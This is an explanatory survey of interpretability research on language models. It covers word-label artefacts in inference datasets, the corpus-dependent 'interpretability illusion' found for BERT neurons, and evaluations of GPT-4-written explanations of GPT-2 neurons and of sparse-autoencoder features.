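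*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found that models like BERT, which read a lot of general text before learning a task, can learn from the few training examples that contradict a shortcut, but still fail when there are too few of them. These older classifiers learned inference from one labelled corpus. A current large language model may do the task without that training, so the HANS scores don't estimate how often it would rely on the same rules.

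### Is every link between a word and a label an artefact?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a significance test for individual words. Suppose a word occurs n times and a share p̂ of those occurrences are in examples with a certain label. Write p₀ for the share one would expect if the word carried no information, which is 1/3 for three equally common labels. The test statistic is

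z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

The denominator is the standard deviation that p̂ would have if every occurrence were an independent draw. The SNLI test used a significance level of 0.01, divided by the 28,000 words in the vocabulary to account for testing them all. A word then needs a z of about 5 to be significant.

Suppose a word occurs 900 times, 390 of them in contradictions. Its p̂ is 0.433, the denominator is 0.0157, and z is 6.4, so the word counts as an artefact. A word that occurs nine times, seven of them in contradictions, has a more extreme p̂ of 0.78 but a z of only 2.8. The test therefore flags common words that only slightly favour one label, which mutual information would rank low. In SNLI, the words with the highest z for the neutral label were "for" and "to", presumably because workers tended to add a purpose to the premise.

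The test has the same weakness that Kilgarriff found in word counts. The occurrences are not independent, because one crowd worker writes many hypotheses and has favourite words. With a design effect of 3.7, as in the earlier example of clustered tokens, the z of 6.4 would fall to 3.3 and the word would no longer pass. A word with 90,000 occurrences would pass with a share of just 34.2% instead of 33.3%, even though it would hardly help anyone guess the label.

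Gardner and colleagues also checked whether such words influence classifiers. They gave a classifier trained on SNLI one word at a time, with nothing else in either sentence. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z with the 50 words with the lowest. The classifier gave the label a higher probability for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural and may not reflect how a classifier treats the same words in a sentence.

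Their larger claim is that in any language-understanding task, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Their example is the word "amazing", which may well be more common in positive film reviews but can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. A competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone, so the correlation reflects how people write reviews. A test of whether a machine understands language should use data in which no word predicts the label on its own, so that the machine has to combine words.

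They add a simple model of how a corpus departs from this ideal. The model starts with equal numbers of positive and negative examples that contain "amazing", and assumes that the people who build the corpus reject each negative one with probability r. For every positive example, an average of 1 − r negative ones remain, so the expected positive share is about 1/(2 − r), or two thirds when r = 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way only makes the estimate of two thirds more precise.

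Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" predicts a good review, and say that using the word is sensible for someone who just wants to sort reviews. Their claim is about tests of understanding, so whether a correlation is an artefact depends on what the classifier is for as well as on the data.

Even for tests of understanding, "every" seems too strong. They note an exception themselves in a grammar task, deciding whether a phrase belongs to the verb or the noun before it. When the verb is "have" and the phrase starts with "of", the phrase almost always belongs to the noun, and they do not count this as an artefact. Gururangan and colleagues similarly argue that an inference classifier should learn that a dog is an animal. They also warn against simply deleting the easy examples, because removing every contradiction containing "no" would make the word a sign of the other two labels.

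A high z is therefore a reason to look at a word more closely, but it doesn't show whether the word is a real clue or a spurious one.

### Comparing corpora to find spurious words

A second corpus can help distinguish real clues from spurious ones. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the idea that a real clue such as "great" should matter in many kinds of review, whereas "Spielberg" should matter only in film reviews.

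One method runs the same classifier on two corpora and scores each word by the attention it receives, with a penalty for rare words. Attention here means the weights the model uses to combine information from different tokens. The method then rescales the scores in each corpus to run from 0 to 1, subtracts one set from the other, and flags the words with the largest differences as suspect.

This would also flag "delicious", which is a good clue in restaurant reviews but rarely appears in film reviews. So they then replace each flagged word with words of similar meaning and measure the change in the classifier's accuracy. A large change suggests that the classifier relied on that particular word. In one negative review of a kitchen product, replacing "bread" with "loaf" switched the prediction to positive.

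The substitution step can go wrong because an awkward substitute might change a prediction by itself. Another of their examples replaces "iPhone" with "ipod", a different device. Comparing corpora can also miss a spurious word that matters in both. It would probably miss negation in inference data, because workers used negation to write contradictions in different corpora. The second corpus therefore needs to come from a different process, not just from new genres as in MultiNLI. The method also assumes that attention fairly measures a word's importance, which Wang and colleagues treat as an open research question.

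### Explanations outside the training domain

Researchers have also tested whether explanations of individual predictions still fit the classifier on new text. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained BERT to classify reviews from one source and tested it on others. They used five methods that score how much each token contributed to the prediction. To test an explanation, they deleted the highest-scoring tokens and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. They also kept only those tokens and measured how much confidence remained.

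The researchers expected the explanations to get worse on unfamiliar text, but the scores often rose. The table shows the deletion scores for a classifier trained on Yelp business reviews and tested on Yelp and two corpora of film reviews, SST and IMDB. A higher score means a larger fall in the classifier's confidence. DeepLift and scaled attention are two of the five explanation methods.

| How they chose the tokens to delete | Yelp | SST | IMDB |
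|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| DeepLift | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Scaled attention | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

Both DeepLift and random token deletion score better on film reviews, and DeepLift's lead is 0.04 in all three columns. The higher scores probably only mean that the classifier's confidence was easier to disturb on unfamiliar text. In some other pairs of corpora, random deletion beat one or more of the methods. Only scaled attention, which multiplies a token's attention weight by how sensitive the prediction is to that weight, beat random deletion in every pair. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting a method on new text only if it beats this baseline.

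The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 97 on Yelp to 87 on the film reviews in SST and 89 on those in IMDB. DeepLift's small lead over chance stayed the same.

A classifier's written explanation can be wrong even when its label is right. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) tested an inference model that writes a reason for each answer on two unfamiliar corpora, and the first 100 examples in each were checked by hand. Among those with the correct label, about 31% of the explanations were correct on SICK-E, a version of SICK, and only about 2% on MultiNLI, where most of the explanations were nonsense or off-topic.

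## The BERT neuron whose meaning changed with the corpus

A classifier outputs a label with a known meaning, so anyone can compare it with what a word rule predicts. A neuron inside a language model outputs only a number, and researchers have to guess what it represents from the texts that activate it most. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that this method can mislead, using neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT. Among questions from the website Quora, the texts that activated it most were about song titles. Among Wikipedia passages they described historical events with dates, and among passages from novels they had something else in common. A researcher who looked at only one of these corpora would have given the neuron a clear name that a second corpus would have contradicted.

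They call this an interpretability illusion. The activations seem to encode one simple concept, but what they really encode is far more complex.

### How the study worked

The researchers ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four corpora. Two were standard test sets, QQP (Quora questions) and QNLI (questions paired with sentences from Wikipedia). The other two, Wiki and Books, were ordinary text from Wikipedia and novels, the kinds of text Google had trained BERT on.

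BERT places a marker in front of every input, and researchers often use the last layer's vector at that marker as a summary of the sentence. The vector has 768 numbers, and each "neuron" in the study is one of them. A neuron therefore has one activation per sentence instead of one per token.

For each neuron and random direction they examined, the researchers collected the ten sentences in a corpus with the highest activation. As a control, they drew sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators then looked for a pattern in each set, which Vijayakumar describes as a single property that the sentences share, such as their length or similar words. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether its sentences were chosen for high activation or drawn at random.

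| How the ten sentences were chosen | Number of sets | Both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Highest activation of a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

(These numbers seem to count sets from a single corpus each, so there may have been fewer than 25 separate neurons.)

Neurons did no better than random directions. With so few sets, the margin of error on the difference is about 20 percentage points, so neurons could be somewhat better or worse. But if four out of five random directions show a pattern, finding a pattern in a neuron is hardly evidence that the neuron has a meaning.

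The patterns also changed from corpus to corpus, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. A neuron with one stable meaning would have one pattern, and a neuron that looked different in every corpus would have four. But annotators didn't see a pattern in every set. If they saw one in 80% of sets, or 3.2 of a neuron's four, then 2.5 distinct patterns would mean that most of those sets had a pattern of their own.

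### Why almost any direction seems to mean something

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed three causes, which can all operate at once. One is that each corpus covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. The vectors of the four corpora lie in largely separate regions of BERT's activation space. A neuron's axis runs through all these regions, but the ten sentences in a corpus that activate the neuron most come from the edge of that corpus's region. Questions about songs can lie at the edge of the Quora region and dated events at the edge of the Wikipedia region without having anything in common. Even their activations may not be similar, since the highest value in one corpus could be ordinary in another.

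The Alignment Forum post *activation space interpretability may be doomed* makes a more general version of this argument. It describes a hypothetical model that takes two numbers, x and y, and treats them as unrelated, although they happen to lie on a complicated curve in all the available data. Someone who studies the model's activations will notice the curve and may think it meaningful, but none of the model's computations use it. Similarly, ten song questions at the top of a neuron's range show that BERT gives these sentences similar values, but not that it uses the neuron to recognise songs.

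The corpora occupy separate regions of BERT's space, which explains why their themes differ but not why there is a theme at all. The researchers attribute the themes to local semantic coherence, the tendency of sentences close together in that space to resemble each other. The sentences farthest out in a given direction are often close together, so they tend to share a theme.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a corpus consists of 100 clusters of 1,000 similar sentences each. Along a random direction, the cluster centres scatter with a standard deviation of 1, and the sentences in each cluster scatter around its centre with a standard deviation of 0.5, both following bell curves. On average, the farthest of the 100 centres lies 2.5 above the overall mean and the next one 2.1. With those positions, about nine of the top ten sentences come from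 the farthest cluster. Nearly every direction therefore gets a theme, and a corpus with different clusters gives it a different one.

The random directions in the annotation study test this explanation. BERT's training gave them no particular role. If the patterns had come from specialised neurons, random directions should have shown far fewer of them, but they showed about as many as the neurons did.

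The remaining cause is that annotators see patterns that aren't there. Both annotators saw a pattern in four of the 29 sets of random sentences, so each alone must have seen one in at least four. If their mistakes were independent and equally frequent, each annotator's error rate would be about 37%, because 0.37² is about 0.14, or four in 29.

Even so, annotators seeing patterns that aren't there explains little of the main result. If both annotators saw a pattern in 14% of the sets that had none and never missed a real one, about 77% of the neurons' sets must have had a real pattern for the overall rate to reach 80%. The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most really were about songs, and a more careful annotator would have given the same answer.

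### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues classify the concepts a direction can represent by how widely they hold. For a global concept, higher activation goes with more of the concept in any kind of text. A dataset-level concept holds only in the region of activation space that one corpus occupies. A local concept holds only in a small neighbourhood, such as among the sentences in one corpus with the highest activations.

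Top-activating examples can't show whether a concept is local, dataset-level or global. The four corpora averaged about 156,000 sentences, so the top ten are less than 0.01% of a typical corpus. If "song titles" is a dataset-level concept for neuron 221, Quora questions with middling activations should mention songs more often than those with low activations. If it is only a local concept, songs will be common among the top activations and equally rare everywhere else. A global concept would require the same trend in Wikipedia and in novels, where the top-activating examples had other themes.

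### How many token rules hold in a second corpus

The researchers looked for meanings that extend over a neuron's whole range of activation by sorting the sentences of a corpus into groups by the neuron's activation and measuring how often individual tokens occurred in each group. A neuron and a token form a monotonic pair if the token's frequency rises at every step from the lowest group to the highest, or falls at every step. For example, "song" might occur in 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9 of every thousand sentences across five groups. If the token had nothing to do with the neuron, all 120 orders of the five frequencies would be equally likely. Two of those orders are monotonic, so the chance rate is 1.7%.

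This is the study's most direct evidence on token-level explanations, though a monotonic pair is a much weaker rule than a lookup table. In a monotonic pair, the token only becomes steadily more or less common as the activation rises.

| Corpora | Monotonic in each | Monotonic in each, in the same direction | Expected in the same direction if the corpora were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one corpus | 23–30% | | |
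| Books and QNLI | 7.4% | 5.9% | about 3% |
| All four | 1.9% | 1.6% | under 0.1% |

Within a single corpus, word rules are easy to find. The share was 27.0% in Books, and even the lowest share, 23%, was more than 13 times the chance rate. These figures don't measure how well the rules hold in other corpora.

Take a rule found in Books, such as a token that becomes more common as a neuron's activation rises. The probability that it holds in the same direction in QNLI is

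5.9 / 27.0 = 22%

Out of 100 rules from Books, about 22 hold in QNLI and about six reverse, since (7.4 − 5.9) / 27.0 is 5.6%. The rest show no steady trend in either direction. For comparison, somewhat under a quarter of all pairs are monotonic in QNLI, so if rises and falls are equally common, about 11% are monotonic in any given direction. Knowing that a rule holds in Books therefore roughly doubles the chance that it holds in QNLI, but the rule will still usually fail.

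Regression to the mean explains only a small part of these failures. Chance alone should make 1.7% of pairs monotonic in Books, so about six of the 100 rules are flukes, but 78 fail. There could be slightly more flukes because sentences from the same novel share vocabulary and probably have similar activations. Some other rules may be real in QNLI but hidden by noise, since a single group out of order breaks a monotonic sequence. Testing rules from one half of Books on the other half would show how often that happens.

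The chance rate of 1.7% is for a single corpus, so it is the wrong baseline for the 1.9% figure, which covers all four. If the corpora were unrelated, with 23% to 30% of pairs monotonic in each, between 0.3% and 0.8% of pairs would be monotonic in all four. Only one in eight of those would have the same direction in every corpus, or less than 0.1% of all pairs. The actual share is 1.6%, at least 16 times as high.

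Some token rules therefore hold across very different kinds of text. They are the study's best evidence for global concepts, though the researchers regard it as tentative. Only about one in 17 of the rules found in Books (1.6 / 27.0) holds in the same direction in all three other corpora. Even these rules don't prove that the neuron responds to the token itself, because a neuron that responds to questions in general could be monotonic with "what", "how" and the question mark.

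### Limits of the study

The study covers one model and mostly its last layer, although a quick look at layers 2 and 7 gave similar results. The annotators read only 87 sets of sentences. The token analysis used far more data and no human judgement, so its result is more reliable than the annotators'.

Sentence vectors are also a special case. Google trained the vector at BERT's marker only on a side task, judging whether one passage followed another in the original text, so it was not directly trained to summarise a sentence's content. GPT models have no such marker vector. The 768 numbers are also positions in a layer's output, whereas many later studies examine neurons inside a layer, each with its own activation function. BERT's design does little to favour these 768 axes over other directions, which may be why they did no better than random directions.

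In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) studied the same BERT model without using a corpus. For each of 924 neurons across its 12 layers, they started from a random input and adjusted it step by step to make the neuron as active as possible, reaching an average activation of 42.5. They then tried every word in BERT's vocabulary. The best word for each neuron produced an average activation of 1.28, about 3% as high. They conclude that single neurons do not, in general, stand for words.

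The 3% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the artificial inputs lie in a part of the space that no words occupy. BERT never receives anything like them in normal use. A neuron could activate whenever one word appears in real text, and only then, yet still respond far more strongly to an artificial input. Optimising inputs for groups of 250 to 450 neurons gave a more useful result. Those inputs did end up close to words in meaning, which suggests that BERT represents a word across hundreds of neurons.

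### One neuron with several meanings?

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) attributes the conflicting interpretations to "subtle polysemanticity". A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. On this view, neuron 221 responds to song titles, to dated events and to whatever the passages from novels had in common, and each corpus reveals one of these responses.

The geometric explanation doesn't require the neuron to have several meanings, because every corpus has ten sentences that activate the neuron most, whatever the neuron does. Comparing activations across corpora would help to distinguish this explanation from polysemanticity. If song questions and dated events both activate the neuron more than nearly all other text, the neuron is polysemantic. If ordinary Wikipedia sentences activate it more than the song questions do, the song theme appeared only because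 somebody looked at Quora alone.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) made a similar check on an image model in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They labelled 123 neurons in a scene-classification network twice, using a different collection of images each time. The method labels a neuron with whichever object marked in the images best matches the areas where the neuron is active. The two collections gave very different labels for 60 of the neurons, or 69 by a count in the appendix. Neuron 239 was labelled "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other.

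If those neurons had been polysemantic, they should have matched both labels. But the other collection's label usually scored below the method's cut-off for a match, and only seven neurons responded to both. However, many of the labels were poor. Most of the example labels from one collection scored under 0.1, against a cut-off of 0.04, so a small change in the images could have given another object the highest score.

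The same study found the problem in directions trained to detect specific concepts. For each of 32 concepts, such as "ceiling" or "box", Ramaswamy and colleagues trained one direction on each image collection. Most of these directions detected their concept reasonably well, but the two directions for the same concept were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.08, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The researchers suspect that this happened because the collections contain different mixes of images. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the images in one and 0.5% in the other.

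### Specialised neurons and more varied text

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) argue in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* that the illusion affects only some neurons. They studied neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia that promote one particular next token. They expect these neurons to be more consistent than BERT's general-purpose neurons, because each one helps predict the same token whatever the context.

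That is plausible for what such a neuron does to the output, but less plausible for what activates it. In one of their own examples, a neuron that promotes "number" gets its input from one part of the network in phrases like "peaked at number one" and from another part in phrases like "passport number". Someone who studied the neuron only on music journalism would conclude that it is about rankings, while someone who used only official forms would conclude that it is about identification.

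Vijayakumar's survey describes another group of BERT neurons that seem specialised, the "knowledge neurons" of Dai and colleagues, which contribute most when the model fills in the missing word of a factual statement. Dai and colleagues used sentences that isolate one fact and searched for neurons that affected a particular answer. A few neurons could pass that search even if most have no stable meaning, so this result need not conflict with the one for neuron 221. Showing that the knowledge neurons have a stable meaning would still require a second corpus.

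Neo and colleagues also argue that the variety of their text guards against this problem. They used the Pile, a large corpus that combines code, books, academic writing and other sources. Each of the 50 sets of top-activating examples they tallied included at least two of these sources, and 46 included three or more. This is somewhat reassuring, but a set of 20 examples could include two sources and still have 19 examples from one of them. They acknowledge that a neuron might reach its maximum only in one kind of text, which would then supply all the examples, and that they did not study activations below the top of the range.

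Pooling corpora can even hide the problem. As Yan and colleagues set out, many scores for neuron explanations estimate how well the neuron's activation matches a concept on texts drawn at random from some source. For a pool of several corpora, a score such as accuracy is just a weighted average:

pooled accuracy = Σ_k w_k · A_k

where w_k is the share of texts from corpus k and A_k is the explanation's accuracy there. Suppose an explanation is right on 95% of news articles and 30% of forum posts. In a pool with 90% news, its accuracy is 88.5%, which looks fine. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) takes the more useful lesson from the BERT result that researchers should choose their corpus well or confirm an explanation on several.

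The best corpus is often text like the model's training data, and Ramaswamy and colleagues give the equivalent advice for images. This is hard for large language models. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), which lists sensitivity to the choice of corpus as an open problem, notes that the full training data is too large to use and that any part of it may leave out concepts the model relies on. It suggests starting with a small collection and adding text likely to contain new concepts. That would make the collection more complete, but an average over it could still hide a rule that works in only one part.

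### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have published a full repeat of the 2021 design on a newer language model. The closest results come from work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that 50 randomly chosen neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet typically activated in several unrelated contexts, and that SAE features were significantly easier to interpret. For 82% of the features, no neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. These results fit the view that single neurons are poor units of meaning in newer models too, but they don't show whether the apparent meaning of a neuron or a feature would change with the corpus.

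*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) did check one feature of Llama 3.1 8B on a second corpus. The feature seemed to signal hallucination, meaning statements that the source documents do not support. The researchers had found it on RAGTruth, a corpus of answers that language models wrote from such documents. The examples that activated it most in the sparse autoencoder's training corpus fitted the same description.

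They also gave GPT-5 only the written explanation and had it predict the feature's activation on 24 new RAGTruth examples. Its predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.67. Those examples came from the original corpus, so they don't test whether the meaning carried over to a different one. The evidence for that comes from people who already had an explanation in mind when they read the top-activating examples for a single feature.

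## Written explanations of GPT-2 neurons

Annotators named the BERT neurons by reading ten sentences at a time, which is far too slow for a whole model. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 do the reading instead. They published a written explanation and a score for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters. The score mostly measures how well an explanation fits a neuron's strongest activations in one corpus, which limits its use for deciding which explanations to trust.

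### Explain, simulate, score

The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on many 64-token excerpts and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports that there were 50,000 excerpts and that the top 20 for each neuron served as examples. GPT-4 read a few of these examples as lists of tokens with their activations, then wrote a short phrase describing what the neuron responds to.

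To score the phrase, the researchers gave GPT-4 only the phrase and some excerpts and had it predict the neuron's activation at each token, a step they call simulation. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 is a perfect match (apart from scale) and 0 is no relationship.

Most explanations scored poorly. OpenAI reported over 1,000 that scored at least 0.8, but said most of the neurons they described were not very interesting. It also warned that even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on out-of-distribution text, since they only describe a correlation.

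### Why top-activating excerpts flatter an explanation

A neuron is inactive on most tokens, so a few random excerpts may contain no strong activations. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported a "top-and-random" score, which mixes top-activating excerpts with random ones. The scores of 0.8 and above are top-and-random scores, calculated from five excerpts of each type.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on "Canada", which makes up one token in 100,000. Its activation is 3 on various unrelated tokens that together make up one in 1,000. In 50,000 excerpts, "Canada" occurs about 32 times, enough to fill the 20 excerpts with the highest activations. GPT-4 writes "mentions of Canada", and the simulation predicts 10 on that word and 0 everywhere else.

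The five top excerpts each contain "Canada" once, while the neuron's weaker activations appear less than once, on average, across all ten excerpts. The explanation scores 0.99 on these excerpts. It would score 0.32 on a very large random sample of text, because "Canada" accounts for only a tenth of the variance in the neuron's activation. The sample has to be large because the chance that ten random excerpts would contain the word is less than 1%.

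The score can also miss the opposite error, an explanation that covers too much. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, imagine a neuron that is active on "2000" but not on "2001", with the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". If a share q of excerpts contain "2001", the probability that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

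1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q

With q = 0.001, the explanation would get a perfect score about 99.5% of the time, even though half of what it covers is wrong. (This is a little harsh on the score. An excerpt that mentions 2000 may well mention 2001 too, so the five top excerpts could reveal the error.)

*Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, shows how easily people accept this sort of evidence. It presents a layer 5 neuron that GPT-4 linked to citations, and treats the neuron's real activations on an excerpt with a scripture reference as confirmation. Those activations fit the explanation, but they can't show what else activates the neuron.

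### The lookup table as a rival

Bills and colleagues also compared the explanations with a lookup table of each neuron's mean activation for every token. In another variant, GPT-4 wrote an explanation after seeing only the tokens with the highest mean activations.

The table is hard to beat because it is the best token-level rule for its own corpus. The square of its correlation is the share of the variance that token identity explains, so a score of 0.5 on random text means a share of 25%. An explanation that scores higher than the table must be using context. The researchers found neurons for similes, among others, by looking for cases where token baselines performed poorly.

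Atkinson and Feucht report that the scores in this comparison were generally low and fell in deeper layers. The fall in the table's scores means that context accounts for more of the variance in those layers. This fits the results of Gurnee and colleagues, whose previous-token neurons were mostly in layers 4 to 6, later than most of the single-word neurons. It is less clear why the scores of the written explanations fell. GPT-4 may have missed the relevant context, or the context may be hard to put into a short phrase.

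Depth is only a rough guide, though. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) found neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 small that depend on the surrounding text, for example on whether it is in Commonwealth or American English.

The table and the explanations seem to have been tested only on the kind of text they came from. The scoring excerpts came from GPT-2's training corpus, and OpenAI's documentation for the released data, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, mentions no other corpus. The comparison therefore can't show whether a table would still work on court rulings or chat logs.

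One can try to improve the table by storing some context with each token. *Neuron to Graph* tested one table that stored the highest activation seen for each token, and another that also stored the five tokens before it. The table without context will tend to predict too much activity, because one strong activation gives a token a high prediction in every context. The table with context will tend to predict too little, because the same six-token sequence rarely recurs. *Neuron to Graph* concludes that the right amount of context depends on the neuron.

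### Testing the most confident explanations

Huang and colleagues examined 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that, by their count, scored at least 0.8. These were the best 0.6% of the whole collection. For each explanation they built two sets of sentences:

- To find words that should activate the neuron but don't, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each one in a sentence.
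- To find activity that the explanation leaves out, they searched a large corpus for phrases that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each phrase fitted the explanation.

They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid and removed the rest. A neuron counted as active on a phrase if its activation was above zero on any of the phrase's tokens.

On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the phrases that fitted its explanation (a precision of 0.64), and only half of the phrases that activated it fitted the explanation (a recall of 0.50). Explanations of a word's form, such as its spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. The F1 score was 0.56 for the real explanations and 0 when the researchers paired neurons with random ones, so GPT-4's explanations clearly captured something about the neurons they described.

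Among these 300, explanations with higher scores from GPT-4 were not better: the correlation between score and F1 was −0.1. But all the scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range makes any correlation hard to see. The score may still separate decent explanations from very bad ones.

These numbers also don't measure how often an explanation fails in ordinary text, because a rare word on GPT-3.5's list counts as much as a common one, and recall depends on how many activating phrases the researchers added. A threshold of zero is also strict, given that OpenAI claimed only that the explanations account for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour.

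### The "days of the week" neuron

One neuron had the explanation "days of the week". It was active on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class every Wednesday evening, but not on "Thursday" in a sentence saying that Thursday is usually reserved for grocery shopping. It was also consistently active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they came after "on".

The days that failed to activate the neuron did not have "on" in front of them. A better explanation might be "something that follows 'on', such as a day or a website", but this is also incomplete, because the neuron activates on "every Wednesday", which has no "on".

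GPT-4 could easily have arrived at the simpler answer if most of the top excerpts contained phrases like "on Monday", because days of the week would be the obvious theme. The explanation should work fairly well on news reports, which are full of such phrases. But a school timetable lists days without "on", so the explanation would often be wrong there, and the mean activation on "Monday" would fall, as it did for "charge" on the physics forum.

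Another neuron's explanation was "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", but the neuron responded about as strongly to a "drastic" impact as to a "negligible" one. It may respond to the size of a change, whether small or large. Among 100 explanations with errors of this type, Huang and colleagues found at least six that involved opposites. More often, the unexplained activity was on a different but coherent topic.

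### Swapping activations between prompts

An explanation can predict a neuron's activation even if the model doesn't use the neuron for the concept in the explanation. To test for this, Huang and colleagues swapped activations between prompts. For example, GPT-2 XL should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If the model uses a neuron to represent the year, giving that neuron the value it has in "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001.

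The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. For each task, the researchers ranked the neurons by how confidently GPT-4 had linked them to the relevant concept, then swapped a growing share of them, starting from the top. On most tasks, this changed the answer about as often as swapping randomly chosen neurons did. Explanations about numbers did somewhat better.

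Choosing neurons by how well their activations tracked the concept in the test prompts worked far better. In the first layer, the top 20% by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. This method had an advantage because it used the test prompts themselves, but its success shows that useful neurons existed and that GPT-4's explanations didn't identify them. No single neuron changed the answer by itself in any task, which may be due more to how widely GPT-2 spreads information than to any fault in the explanations.

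Bills and colleagues had a causal test of their own, which they used less because it was expensive. They replaced a neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how far the model's next-token predictions moved:

ablation score = 1 − (average change with simulated activations) / (average change with the neuron fixed at its mean)

A score of 1 means the simulated activations leave the model's predictions unchanged, and 0 means they do no better than a constant. Bills and colleagues found that the ordinary correlation was a reasonable stand-in for this score. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' findings, since simulated activations can be good substitutes for the real ones even if the neuron does little to convey the concept to the rest of the model.

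### Repairs

OpenAI had some success in raising the scores by using counterexamples. GPT-4 suggested texts that might contradict its explanation, the researchers measured the neuron's activations on them, and GPT-4 revised the explanation. This should work best for explanations that are too broad, a fault that *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) also notes in the 2023 results. For the weekday neuron, a few sentences that start with "Thursday" would show that the explanation is too broad. GPT-4 is less likely to suggest "on Google", because the explanation gives no reason to test it.

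Bills and colleagues also tried changing the unit to suit the explanation. They started with a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to match the explanation better, and repeated these steps. The resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in that layer. Part of that gain comes from the procedure itself, which adjusts each direction to raise its score.

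A more direct fix is to show the explaining model more than the top examples. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) did this for SAE features, which scored well above neurons. They drew examples from the whole range of a feature's activation, either at random or equally from each tenth of the range (decile). They also scored explanations on all ten deciles with fuzzing (for marked tokens) and detection (for whole texts), the two tests that Heap and colleagues later used.

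On average, both ways of sampling beat using only the top examples, but individual features could go either way:

| Feature | Examples shown | Fuzzing accuracy | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Buffer" and related words | Top only | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| "Buffer" and related words | Whole range | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Food and leftovers | Top only | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food and leftovers | Whole range | 0.57 | 0.54 |

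For the first feature, the top examples suggested the concept of a buffer, but the wider sample also included "buff" and the television character Buffy. For the second, the weaker examples obscured the theme, and the explanation mentioned only prepositions and articles in vague terms. Explanations from top examples were generally better at rejecting texts that did not activate the feature, but worse at recognising texts that activated it weakly, which a score based only on top examples would not have shown.

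Comparing scores on the two tests can reveal a token-level explanation. One feature's explanation, about verbs such as "is" that link a subject to further information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, where guessing would score 0.50. The explanation described the right tokens but not the contexts in which they activated the feature.

This works for a word as common as "is", but not for rare words. The texts without activation are a random sample, and Paulo and colleagues point out that such a sample seldom contains the token in question. If "charge" makes up one token in 10,000, a hundred texts of 32 tokens together contain it about 0.3 times on average. The test then can't distinguish "active on 'charge'" from "active on 'charge' when it means an accusation". Paulo and colleagues suggest choosing harder texts, such as ones that activate similar features.

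Sampling by decile also doesn't replace testing on a second corpus. Paulo and colleagues got median detection accuracies of 0.76 with the Pile and 0.74 with RedPajama-v2, another large text collection, but they seem to have written and scored the explanations on the same corpus in each case. The choice of corpus made more difference to which features they could study. In one large SAE, 15% of features were never active in 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, compared with 1% for the Pile.

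*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) explains each meaning of a neuron separately. The system drafts a long explanation from high-activation examples, splits it into single conditions, and groups similar conditions into meanings. It then revises the explanation of each meaning over about five rounds, using how well it matches the real activations as feedback. Neurons had about five meanings on average in Llama 3.1 8B, and between two and three in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B.

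Explaining a neuron's meanings separately could help with new text. An explanation that covers both senses that activate a neuron could still hold when the mix of senses changes, provided that both appeared in the original text. But the main results don't test this. They compare the full system with a version that also splits the neuron but skips the rewriting, so the gains of about 0.05 to 0.10 in correlation come from the rewriting alone. The system also scores each explanation on texts where that meaning strongly activates the neuron, which is easier than predicting the neuron's activation on arbitrary text.

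### Automatic explanation in 2026

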